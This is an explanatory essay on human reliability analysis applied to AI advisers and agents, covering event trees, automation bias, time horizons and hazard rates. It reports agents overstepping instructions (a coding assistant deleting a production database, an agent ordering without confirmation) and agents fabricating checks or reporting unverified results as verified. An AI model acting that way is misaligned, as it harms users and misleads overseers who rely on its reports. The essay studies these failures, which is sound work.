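Confidential reporting lets an industry learn from errors that did no harm. Pilots in the United States can report a mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that reports do not go straight to the regulator. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes randomly sampled 1,299 reports and found that 75, about 6%, described memory failures. They grouped these into lapses in monitoring, missing cues, habits that replaced an intended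 action, and intentions the pilot had never formed clearly. They attributed the failures to the way normal memory handles routine work, not to a lack of expertise.

Pilots' error reports show how errors happen, but they cannot be used to calculate an error probability because nobody knows how many errors went unreported. Pilots also cannot report errors they never noticed, so the industry needs observers as well.

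### The individual and the organisation

Organisations can help people notice, remember and doubt, but memory is the easiest to support because a written list or log holds the steps. Someone still has to remember to start the list, and Dismukes and Berman blame distraction for most failures to do so. Noticing depends on the individual's attention, but designers and managers decide how conspicuous an error is, how many other tasks compete for attention during a watch, and how long the watch lasts.

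Doubt is the hardest to instil from outside. The Helios pilots misinterpreted a warning, and a written procedure gives little help to someone who is sure it does not apply. An organisation can bring in someone who does not share the mistaken belief and give them the authority to speak up. It can also undo this by demanding strict compliance with procedures while rewarding punctuality. Dismukes and Berman warn that pilots then conclude that the procedures are a formality.

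One of their findings suggests that much of the reliability lies outside the individual. Pilots in their first year on an aircraft type and in their role made no more deviations than those with longer service. The two airlines that supplied nearly all the data hire only experienced pilots, so this does not show that novices would do as well. But it is consistent with selection, training and common procedures leading qualified pilots to perform similarly.

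Someone outside the crew also has to keep checking that the crew still follows the practices. A pilot who stops looking at the switches still has uneventful flights, so the habit can fade for years without the pilot or the airline noticing.

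## How have safety engineers brought AI into human reliability analysis so far?

Human reliability analysts have mostly treated AI like earlier automation, such as the systems that have done much of the flying on airliners for decades. In their studies, AI is usually equipment that makes an operator's error more or less likely. Few of the studies estimate how often the AI itself goes wrong.

### Where would AI go in the method?

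Skogstad and colleagues described three difficulties in 2024. The most immediate is that the methods have no factor specifically for AI. In SPAR-H, the factor for equipment and displays already covers software quality, so an analyst could count a poor AI system there. The analyst could also treat an AI system that is hard to follow as added complexity, and an operator who misunderstands it as badly trained. But the multipliers for these factors predate such systems. An analyst who uses them for AI assumes that a misleading recommendation raises the error rate about as much as a badly designed panel does.

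AI also changes the operator's job. Operators who supervise a reliable machine lose skill and alertness, and this loss is hard to quantify because it is gradual. Automation can add work too. Chesley Sullenberger, the airline captain who landed on the Hudson River, has explained that pilots now have to reset several systems after a last-minute change of runway, which takes longer than it would take a skilled pilot to work out the new approach.

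Other effects of AI don't show up as a step in any task. An AI system may lead a company to employ fewer people, lower the standing of a profession, or force operators to relearn it each time it changes. Skogstad and colleagues think analysts will have to find these effects through interviews and observation, but offer no way to quantify them.

They also point to Petro-HRA, a method for the oil industry that has a factor for teamwork. AI might fit under that factor if analysts came to see it as more like a person than software, an idea that "seems like science fiction at the moment". The idea seems less far-fetched now. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that in July 2025 Replit's coding assistant deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Months earlier, a journalist had asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap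 eggs, and it placed a $31.43 order without asking for confirmation. A teamwork factor would not have covered either case, because it adjusts the probability of human error, and in both cases the agent made the mistake.

### A tree for good and bad advice

Most attempts to extend HRA still focus on the human operator and treat AI as an adviser. *Nuclear AI Wiki* (Hildebrandt, 2026), a set of linked pages on AI agents in nuclear plants, examines how this would affect the standard methods. Its page *PSA Integration* adds two forks to the event tree for each piece of AI advice, one for whether the advice is correct and one for whether the operator follows or overrides it.

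Suppose the advice is wrong 5% of the time, and operators accept 40% of the wrong advice and override 2% of the correct advice. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Advice | Operator | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Follows it | Right action | 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931 |
| Correct | Overrides it | Possible error | 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 |
| Wrong | Follows it | Error | 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.020 |
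| Wrong | Overrides it | Right action | 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.030 |

Wrong advice leads to a bad action in 2% of cases. Operators could cause nearly as many bad actions by rejecting good advice, because good advice is 19 times as common.

In Hildebrandt's preliminary analysis, most of the uncertainty in the result comes from the AI's error rate and the operators' tendency to accept its advice without checking it. The next table shows how often wrong advice leads to a bad action for different values of both.

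| Share of wrong advice that operators accept | Advice wrong 5% of the time | Advice wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 4% | 1.6% |
| 100% | 5% | 2% |

If operators accept everything an AI adviser recommends, an adviser that is wrong 2% of the time causes as many bad actions as one that is wrong 5% of the time but whose operators catch 60% of its errors. This could easily happen, since people check a system less as it proves reliable. Stein (2026) warns in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* that a review aid with 95% accuracy may be most harmful after users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary.

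Whether the adviser lowers the failure rate also depends on how often the crew accepts wrong advice. THERP's diagnosis model gives a crew a 1% chance of failing to diagnose the problem within twenty minutes of a clear warning. If the crew always follows correct advice, an adviser that is wrong 5% of the time lowers this chance only if the crew accepts less than 20% of the wrong advice. If the crew accepts 40%, the chance of failure doubles to 2%.

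Even these figures are optimistic. The tree counts overriding wrong advice as a success, but an operator can reject a bad recommendation and still choose a bad action. It also has no branch for an AI system that stays silent when it should raise an alarm. Stein calls this failure an error of omission, in which people take the silence to mean that nothing is wrong. Adding a second person may not help much, because in one experiment teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation did not flag.

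### The operator as a dependent checker

The rate at which operators accept wrong AI advice is a form of dependence, where the AI makes the error and the operator is the checker. If a crew would err 1% of the time without the AI and accepts 40% of its wrong advice, THERP's formula gives a degree of dependence of (0.40 − 0.01) ÷ 0.99, or 0.39, which is between THERP's moderate and high levels.

THERP already has levels for this middle ground, so it is no great obstacle by itself, although Nuclear AI Wiki argues that existing models handle it badly. The wiki's summary *Report 5* makes a stronger objection, that the operator's chance of error now depends on both the previous action and the AI's recommendation, and SPAR-H's dependence rules cannot account for both.

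The AI and the crew also read the same instruments. At Halden, half the crews missed the leaking steam generator when the radiation readings failed, and an AI adviser working from the same readings might well have missed it too. The advice would then be wrong most often when the crew is least able to catch it, so an average acceptance rate would understate the risk. Hildebrandt suggests ATHEANA for such cases, because an AI recommendation that makes the wrong action look right is a new kind of error-forcing context.

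### How often do people accept wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output without checking it or looking for evidence. Most of Stein's evidence on how often this happens comes from medicine and aviation. In studies, clinicians given computer advice switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 6% to 11% of consultations. Stein does not report how often the advice was wrong, so we cannot calculate the tree's acceptance rate from these figures.

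An experiment with hospital residents reading electrocardiograms comes closer. The residents were right 57% of the time unaided and 48% of the time with advice from a system that the researchers had deliberately made inaccurate. So the advice caused errors in at least 16% of the readings (9 of every 57) that the residents would otherwise have gotten right.

In a large randomized study, clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased system also explained its reasoning, the loss was 9.1 points, but the difference between the two losses was not statistically significant.

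Asking people what they would do is less reliable than watching what they do. Some pilots told researchers they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but shut one down in the simulator when they got such an alert. An analyst who interviews operators, as Bell and Swain did, would probably underestimate the acceptance rate.

None of these experiments tested operators running a reactor with a language model as adviser. As of April 2026, Nuclear AI Wiki describes every number for AI-assisted nuclear work as illustrative. Hildebrandt therefore recommends starting with pessimistic values and asking whether the adviser still does more good than harm. The most pessimistic assumption is that operators accept all of the AI's advice. The chance of a bad action from wrong advice then equals the AI's error rate, so a cautious analysis of the operator depends on an analysis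 of the AI.

Stein proposes getting better data by planting errors in the AI output that reviewers see and counting how many they catch. If reviewers accepted 20 out of 50 planted errors, the acceptance rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 55%. The planted errors would have to resemble the ones the AI really makes. For the findings that matter most, Stein also wants a qualified reviewer to reach an initial judgement before seeing the AI's output, which should make the check less dependent on the AI.

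### Trust and transparency as shaping factors

Hildebrandt would also add new performance shaping factors. Nuclear AI Wiki's *Performance Shaping Factors* lists the AI system's reliability, how well the operator's trust matches that reliability, the clarity of the AI's messages, and how specific its advice is. Wrong advice is more dangerous when it is specific, because the operator is more likely to act on it.

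A shaping factor multiplies the operator's error probability, but the chance that the AI's advice is wrong is the probability of a separate event with its own shaping factors, so it is a mistake to call the AI's reliability a shaping factor. Trust affects the outcome mainly by changing how much advice the operator accepts, so an analyst who sets an acceptance rate and also multiplies for excessive trust would count the same weakness twice.

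The randomized study gives little support for assuming that transparency, in the form of explanations, lowers the error rate much. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) distinguishes explaining how a system works internally, which he does not expect from AI, from explaining why it reached a particular conclusion, which may be achievable. An analyst would need to know which kind of explanation a system offers and have data on whether it helps.

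### Listing human and AI steps together

Some safety engineers do give the AI steps of its own. SHERPA (the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach), which David Embrey introduced in 1986, starts with a task analysis. The analyst then goes through the steps, asking how each could fail. In *AI Agents and Human Performance*, Dominic Furniss, of the consultancy Human Reliability Associates, extends it to mixed teams. He starts with a job of three steps, in which an operator checks a reading, the operator adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change. With AI, the job has seven:

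1. The AI monitors the reading.
2. The AI alerts the operator to a deviation.
3. The operator reviews the AI's recommendation.
4. The operator confirms or overrides it.
5. The AI adjusts the valve.
6. The operator monitors the result.
7. The supervisor reviews the AI's log and approves.

The people now have four steps instead of three, and all four are checks or approvals. If the AI misses the deviation at step 1, the operator's check cannot work because there is no recommendation to review.

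Furniss includes failures that a list written for people would lack, such as invented facts. He describes an AI system that searched incident records for patterns and returned hundreds of "glass-related" incidents, most of which only mentioned equipment with glass parts. He also warns against building the task list from official rules. Nurses in one study sometimes gave urgent, low-risk drugs before a doctor had prescribed them, which hospital rules forbade. An AI system built on those rules might have blocked the treatment.

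Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, examine each point where the AI hands something to a person. In their hypothetical example, an AI system recommends a landing order that an air traffic controller can't understand in time. The controller may follow it anyway, or may start ignoring the system even when it is right. They also ask how much the system's answer varies for the same input, which an analyst could measure with repeated runs. Neither they nor Furniss assigns any probabilities.

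Engineers who study remote driving have gone further in applying HRA's factors to the machine. Driverless taxi companies need remote staff to help vehicles that get into trouble. In *Human-Autonomy Teams*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025) take each factor that affects the remote operator and look for a counterpart in the driving system.

| Factor | Remote operator | Driving system |
|---|---|---|
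| Attention | How the operator divides attention | How the system allocates its computing resources |
| Physical condition | Alertness, fatigue, impairment | Worn or badly calibrated sensors, limits on memory, energy and processing |
| Experience | Training and earlier work with the system | "System maturity", meaning the range of its data, its test results and the conditions it is certified for |
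| Risk tolerance | How much risk the operator will accept | The safety margins and confidence thresholds that trigger a fallback |

They don't give the driving system a stress factor, and they think team cohesion applies mainly to people. The comparison is useful as a checklist of conditions to test, but it does not justify reusing the human multipliers. Fatigue, for example, builds up over a shift and goes away with sleep, while a badly calibrated camera does neither. They also do not expect vehicles in the same fleet to differ as people do. If one vehicle misreads an unusual junction, the others will probably misread it too, which makes the shared software a possible source of common-cause failure.

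*A generic approach to analysing failures in human–System interaction in autonomy* describes a method for autonomous ships that analyses the operators, software and hardware together, because conventional methods tend to examine only one of them.

### Questions at the 2026 risk conference

The gap remained in July 2026, at the eighteenth Probabilistic Safety Assessment and Management conference (PSAM 18) in Pittsburgh. IAPSAM's *PSAM18 Schedule* (2026) lists three sessions on AI and language models and another on human-AI teaming. One of the conference papers, Jafarli and Al-Douri's *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, analyses the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which a faulty sensor led the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The software followed fixed rules and was not AI in the modern sense,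 but Jafarli and Al-Douri present the case as a test for human-AI collaboration. They estimate that stress and poor attention raised the probability of one crew error, mishandling the control column, from 0.00029 to 0.0008. They do not estimate how often the software would fail, and they leave the failure modes and error probabilities of AI to future work.

Other papers at the conference used language models as tools for analysts. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, warns that the models may invent details of a plant or hide assumptions in fluent prose. Hildebrandt would have them work through a method in small steps, with evidence for each claim and a human reviewer. The Risk Institute (2026) reports on a system that searched 266 publications for links between organizational factors, though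 experts still have to validate what it found. Elsewhere, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *TEAM-SimHRA*, had language models play the crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The simulated Three Mile Island crew took 134.8 minutes to reach the right decision, compared with 138 in reality. This close match is weak evidence of realism, because a hidden moderator corrected agents that strayed from plausible history. Even with those corrections, the two simulations passed only 43.5% and 52.6% of the checks on their realism.

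In a conference paper, Bye asks whether analysts should study the AI alone or together with its operators. He thinks existing HRA methods can still cover the human part, because the person's role matters rather than how engineers built the technology. He doubts that AI brings many failure modes that ordinary automation lacks. This is hard to reconcile with his observation that language models can invent answers, which fixed control software does not do.

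He also notes that AI engineers may be content with answers that are right 94% of the time, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. If checking by operators were the only way to close that gap, they could miss no more than one in every 60,000 wrong answers. In the valve example, THERP's independent checker missed one error in ten.

Bye instead relies on confinement. He describes a machine-learning controller that regulated the level of a tank in a chemical plant. Such a controller has few inputs and outputs, so engineers can test it thoroughly for that one job, and a separate safety system can shut the plant down if it fails. An agent with a command line and access to a company's files can do far more than anyone could test this way. To estimate how often it fails, an analyst would have to measure its errors as it works.

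## Does an AI agent have a steady error rate per step?

Before measuring an agent's errors, an analyst has to decide whether a single number can describe them. It can only if the agent's hazard rate, the probability of failing at the next step given no failure so far, stays constant during a task. The THERP handbook gives an action the same nominal error probability at the third step of a procedure as at the three-hundredth, unless the conditions change, and the baseline p^N also assumes a constant rate. Short trials make an agent look worse at long tasks than it is if its hazard rate falls during a task, and better if the rate rises.

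### A half-life in human minutes

Much of the evidence comes from METR, a research non-profit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR gave AI agents 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, that take skilled people from one second to 30 hours. It defined the length of a task as the average time taken by the people who completed it. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve of each agent's success rate against task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. It was 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the figure for the best agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

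Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that the task would take a person. Then

chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon. This is p^N with human minutes in place of steps, and h works like the half-life of a radioactive isotope. A half-life of 59 minutes means a hazard rate of about 1.2% per human minute. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes Monday's work half the time completes Monday's and Tuesday's work a quarter of the time.

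The same assumption converts one horizon into another:

length at success rate p ÷ length at success rate q = ln(p) ÷ ln(q)

If the error rate per step is steady, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh as long, and the 99% horizon about a 69th. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, shortens the horizon about tenfold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR measured 15.

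Ord drew his curve over METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal comparison, that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable parameters where his has one. His curve's errors do run in a consistent direction, though. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard rate predicts they would be about three times shorter.

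Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that a long task is a chain of subtasks, all of which must succeed. But Kwa and colleagues say that a single mistake causes failure in very few of METR's tasks, so an agent can usually try again. If the hazard rate is constant, it must be the rate of errors the agent makes and doesn't fix, which is closer to Swain's FP than to his P.

Ord's figure is a rate per minute of human time, so an analyst who wants to use it in an HRA event tree also has to count the agent's steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, separates the number of actions a task requires from the time a person would need for it. The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in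 the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and the hazard rate per minute would change as well.

### People fall off more slowly

METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, they would have completed about 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long, but they completed more than 20%.

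Ord suggested that people may be better than agents at correcting earlier failures, which would be an important difference if real. But he also noted that people's success rate could fall more slowly as tasks get longer because the human data pools people of different ability. Even if each person has a constant hazard rate, the weaker ones fail the longer tasks and the stronger ones keep the average up. An agent's curve isn't pooled this way because it comes from a single agent.

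Kwa and colleagues don't put much trust in the human curve either. Their pay scheme rewarded testers for guessing quickly or quitting early when a task was going badly, and some testers lacked the expertise for their tasks. They think the horizon of an hour and a half is artificially low as a result. People are presumably most tempted to give up on long tasks, so if testers had kept trying, their success rate might have fallen even more slowly with task length. The combined effect of the two distortions is unknown.

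### Ord's second thoughts

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard rate. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that wear out or bed in. It adds one number to Ord's formula, the shape k:

chance of success = 0.5^((t ÷ h)^k)

The hazard rate is constant when k = 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every agent, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. This consistency across agents persuaded Ord. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

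The table applies these shapes to an agent, or a person, with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 hours | 13% | 26% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

So agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their horizon, and worse on shorter ones. This is bad news for anyone who needs high reliability, because the 99% horizon shrinks from 52 seconds under the half-life model to three. The curve can't be trusted all the way to the bottom row, because the human fit there gives 0.04 seconds and nobody reads an instruction that fast.

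METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull, and the two give similar horizons at middling success rates. At a 99% success rate, though, the Weibull horizon is only a twentieth as long. If horizons double every seven months, that gap equals two and a half years of progress. Ord considered the Weibull slightly more plausible in advance, but concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

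### A falling curve without a falling hazard

A curve of success against length mixes many tasks together, which is a problem for both of Ord's positions. Suppose half of an agent's tasks carry no risk, and the other half carry a 5% risk of failure at every step. At the first step the pooled hazard rate is 2.5%. After 50 steps, only 7.7% of the runs on risky tasks are still going, so they make up about 7% of all surviving runs, and the pooled hazard rate is about 0.36%. It has fallen sevenfold because most of the runs on risky tasks have already failed, even though no task's hazard rate has changed.

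Ord had already pointed out in a 2025 footnote that some tasks are probably easier per minute than others, and that averaging them would make the hazard rate seem to decline. His 2026 post does not discuss this.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a log-logistic curve whose 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon is compatible with hazard rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. Most of the ratios that Kwa and colleagues reported are in that range. Zhao also simulated tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant hazard rate, and fitted a Weibull curve to the pooled results. The fitted shape parameter was 0.53, and someone who saw only that number would have concluded that the hazard rate declines, as Ord did from 0.6.

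There is good evidence that METR's tasks differ in this way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) measured how often all of an agent's runs on the same task ended the same way. If the runs were independent and the task's length alone set the odds of success, this would happen in about 60% of cases, but it happened in 83%. An agent that fails a task once will usually fail it again, and most of the apparent chance in the pooled curve comes from differences between tasks.

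They also found that for tasks that take a person between two and 30 minutes, difficulty for an agent hardly rises with human time. Difficulty therefore increases much less from three-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in human time. A hazard rate "per minute" means different things at different task lengths.

### Running the same task twice

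Repeated runs can distinguish the two explanations, even though their success curves are identical. In the example with safe and risky tasks, an agent completes 54% of 50-step tasks. If it attempts each task twice, it succeeds both times on about 50% of them, because it always succeeds on the safe tasks. If instead all the tasks were alike and the hazard rate really fell from 2.5% to 0.36%, it would succeed both times on only 29% of them (0.54 × 0.54).

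Zhao measures this by comparing tasks of different lengths. If the hazard rate is constant, two 60-minute runs carry the same total risk as one 120-minute run. Two runs of a 60-minute task should then both succeed as often as one run of a 120-minute task does, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at both lengths. Zhao therefore looks for the task length at which one run succeeds as often as two runs of a shorter task both succeed. If that length is twice the shorter one, the hazard rate is constant. A length more than twice the shorter one suggests a falling hazard rate, and a length less than twice suggests a rising one.

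Zhao applied the test to two public releases of METR's data, one with 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs and the other with 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. The releases share 155 tasks, so they are not independent. A server fault might make runs launched together fail together, which would lower the ratio and make the hazard rate appear to rise. Zhao therefore repeated the comparison using only runs from different batches at least an hour apart. These are the results for the five strongest agents in the older release, with Zhao's estimates converted into length ratios.

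| Agent | Length ratio (constant hazard = 2) | 95% interval | Implied shape k |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.30 | 1.15 to 1.70 | 2.7 |
| o3 | 1.31 | 1.13 to 1.70 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1.23 | 1.09 to 1.45 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.35 | 1.12 to 1.73 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.18 | 1.02 to 1.52 | 4.1 |

All five intervals lie below two, which is the opposite of what Ord concluded from the pooled curve. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that supports the same conclusion. In it, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the length at which one run does. Under a constant hazard rate, it would be four times shorter.

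The newer release gives weaker support. Only five of its ten strongest agents had enough runs in separate batches, and three of those five had intervals below two. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed completing, and left out those whose length METR had estimated, none of the ten had an interval below two. No agent had an interval entirely above two in either release or in any of the main variations of the analysis. Zhao describes this as a failure to find a falling hazard rate, not as proof that there is none.

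The method depends on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. The spread of easy and hard tasks has to be the same at every length, and runs in different batches must not share a hidden cause of failure. Interpreting the results as hazard rates also requires assuming that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour, but METR never observed the same task at two lengths. If longer tasks are also harder in kind, the ratio drops below two even when the hazard rate doesn't rise during a run. Extrapolating from human minutes is risky here too, because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty climbs much faster beyond 30 minutes than just before it.

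### When one error brings on another

Zhao's remedy is to observe the same task at several lengths and to plant errors in it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had already done this with a task simple enough to control completely. They gave a language model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It needed no plan or outside knowledge. Each step was one lookup and one addition, and Sinha and colleagues scored it as correct if the model added the right amount, even when the total was already wrong.

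They tested two families of open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the 15th step without a mistake, which implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per step. The error rate rose as the task went on, so an estimate based only on the first step would have been far too optimistic.

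The rise could come from the conversation getting longer, from the model's own mistakes accumulating in it, or from both. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at the 100th step. Accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors. Larger models largely overcame the effect of length, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at step 100 after an error-free history. But larger size did not prevent the drop caused by errors in the history. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will continue a text full of mistakes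 with more mistakes.

Reasoning models were an exception. Qwen3 models that think in writing before they answer were just as accurate at step 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when none was, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors, but deleting older turns from its history reduced it. Deleting turns works for a running total, where only the latest figure matters, but an agent halfway through a software project would lose information it still needs.

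Reasoning also made much longer runs possible. When Sinha and colleagues gave the models all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and be right at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the error rate is constant, these figures imply about one error in 10,000 steps, one in 1,900 and one in 540, respectively. The lowest rate is about a tenth of the handbook's figure for misreading a digital display, though looking up a word in a list is a different task.

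The effect of self-conditioning on real work is less clear. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures on three agent tests and judged that the pattern resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores described in text). One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The study covered only failed runs, so these percentages don't show how often an agent made an early mistake and still succeeded. METR's records are consistent with newer models being less prone to self-conditioning. Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failures of a 2023 version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 the agent kept repeating an action that had not worked, compared with 2 of 32 failures of o1, an early reasoning model.

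Berman's data on airline crews leave the same question open as METR's curve. Crews that deviated more before takeoff also deviated more afterwards, either because early errors led to later ones or because some crews were more error-prone all along. Researchers could not test this by planting errors in a flight.

### When p^N will do

When a single error fails the task, p^N still holds under self-conditioning, because the formula needs only the error rate up to the first error. It becomes inaccurate when most errors are survivable. Suppose a 100-step task has a 1% error rate per step, and one error in ten is fatal. The agent fails about 10% of the time. If the first error raises the rate to 5% for the rest of the task, the agent fails about 20% of the time. An analyst who measured the error rate only in clean runs would predict only about half of the failures.

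p^N is a fair first estimate when the tasks are of one kind, the analyst has measured p on runs of about the same length, and early errors don't cause later ones. Small departures from a constant hazard rate then matter little. If the success rate is 50% at the measured length, a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6 gives 63% at half that length and 35% at twice that length, while a constant rate gives 71% and 25%. At eight times the measured length, the two success rates differ by a factor of more than 20.

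When tasks differ in risk, assuming a single error rate per step can make the predicted success rate too low or too high, depending on whether the error rate was measured at the first step or inferred from long tasks. In the example of safe and risky tasks, an analyst who uses the 2.5% error rate from the first step predicts that the agent will complete 28% of 50-step tasks, but it completes 54%. Inferring the error rate from long tasks is more dangerous because it underestimates failures on short tasks, where people expect reliability. A 54% success rate over 50 steps implies an error rate of 1.2% per step and therefore 88% success on ten-step tasks, but the actual figure is 80%. The analyst can avoid both errors by estimating the per-step success rate p for each kind of task, calculating p^N for each, and then averaging the results. The average still doesn't apply to either kind of task,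 and a user with a risky 50-step task has an 8% chance of success.

The newest agents' success rates on long tasks are hard to check. Zhao's fit gives GPT-5.2 a 50% horizon of about 17 hours, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities METR tracks were also getting harder to measure. For these agents, a p^N estimate for a week's work extrapolates beyond any task METR has timed. Chen and colleagues list it as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

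An analyst can directly test the assumption of a constant hazard rate for a particular job. If the result can be checked at the halfway point, the agent can run both half the job and the whole job many times. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent that completes the half 80% of the time will complete the whole 64% of the time. Telling 64% from 70% takes several hundred runs, far more than METR's eight per task, but an agent can do that many, unlike a reactor crew.

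## Do AI agents notice and repair their own errors?

The baseline p^N treats every error as fatal, but on most tasks an agent can make a mistake and put it right. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, allow for this with a model in which a run is always in one of three states. It is clean while nothing is wrong, contaminated while it carries an error that the agent could still correct, and failed once nothing can save it. These are the chances of each move at every step:

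| State now | Clean next | Contaminated next | Failed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here q is the chance at each step that a clean run picks up an error, r is the chance that the agent repairs an existing error, and b is the chance that the error becomes fatal. Wang and colleagues chose 3% for q and 5% for b as an illustration, without measuring either. If the agent never repairs an error, about 11% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If r is 25%, about 64% have not.

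| Chance of repair per step (r) | Errors repaired in time | Runs not failed after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 11% |
| 5% | 50% | 31% |
| 10% | 67% | 44% |
| 25% | 83% | 64% |
| 50% | 91% | 77% |

Halving the error rate to 1.5%, with no repair, also gives 31%. In this example, a 5% chance per step of fixing a mistake helps an agent as much as making half as many mistakes.

The middle column is r ÷ (r + b). The remainder, b ÷ (r + b), is Swain's F, the chance that an error causes a failure. When r is 25%, F is one in six, and a long run fails at a rate of roughly 3% × 1/6, or 0.5%, per step. This hazard rate starts lower because a run cannot fail until the agent has made an error. It levels off after about ten steps if r is 25%, and after about a hundred if r is zero. A short trial can therefore make an agent look more reliable than it is, even when q, r and b never change.

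### Errors in runs that failed

Wang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude annotate 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, which worked mostly on answering questions. For each run, Claude looked for the earliest fault that led to the final failure. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. About two in five faults were wrong decisions by an agent that had the information it needed. A quarter were fabrications, such as an agent reporting a check it had never made.

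In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), the agent had this evidence and did not act on it. Usually the agent never mentioned it, but in 19 runs the agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some response, usually a new plan or another try. Four responses removed part of the faulty state, but none removed all of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the same problem came back in another form. Whaley and Kelly described the same pattern in the control room after a misdiagnosis.

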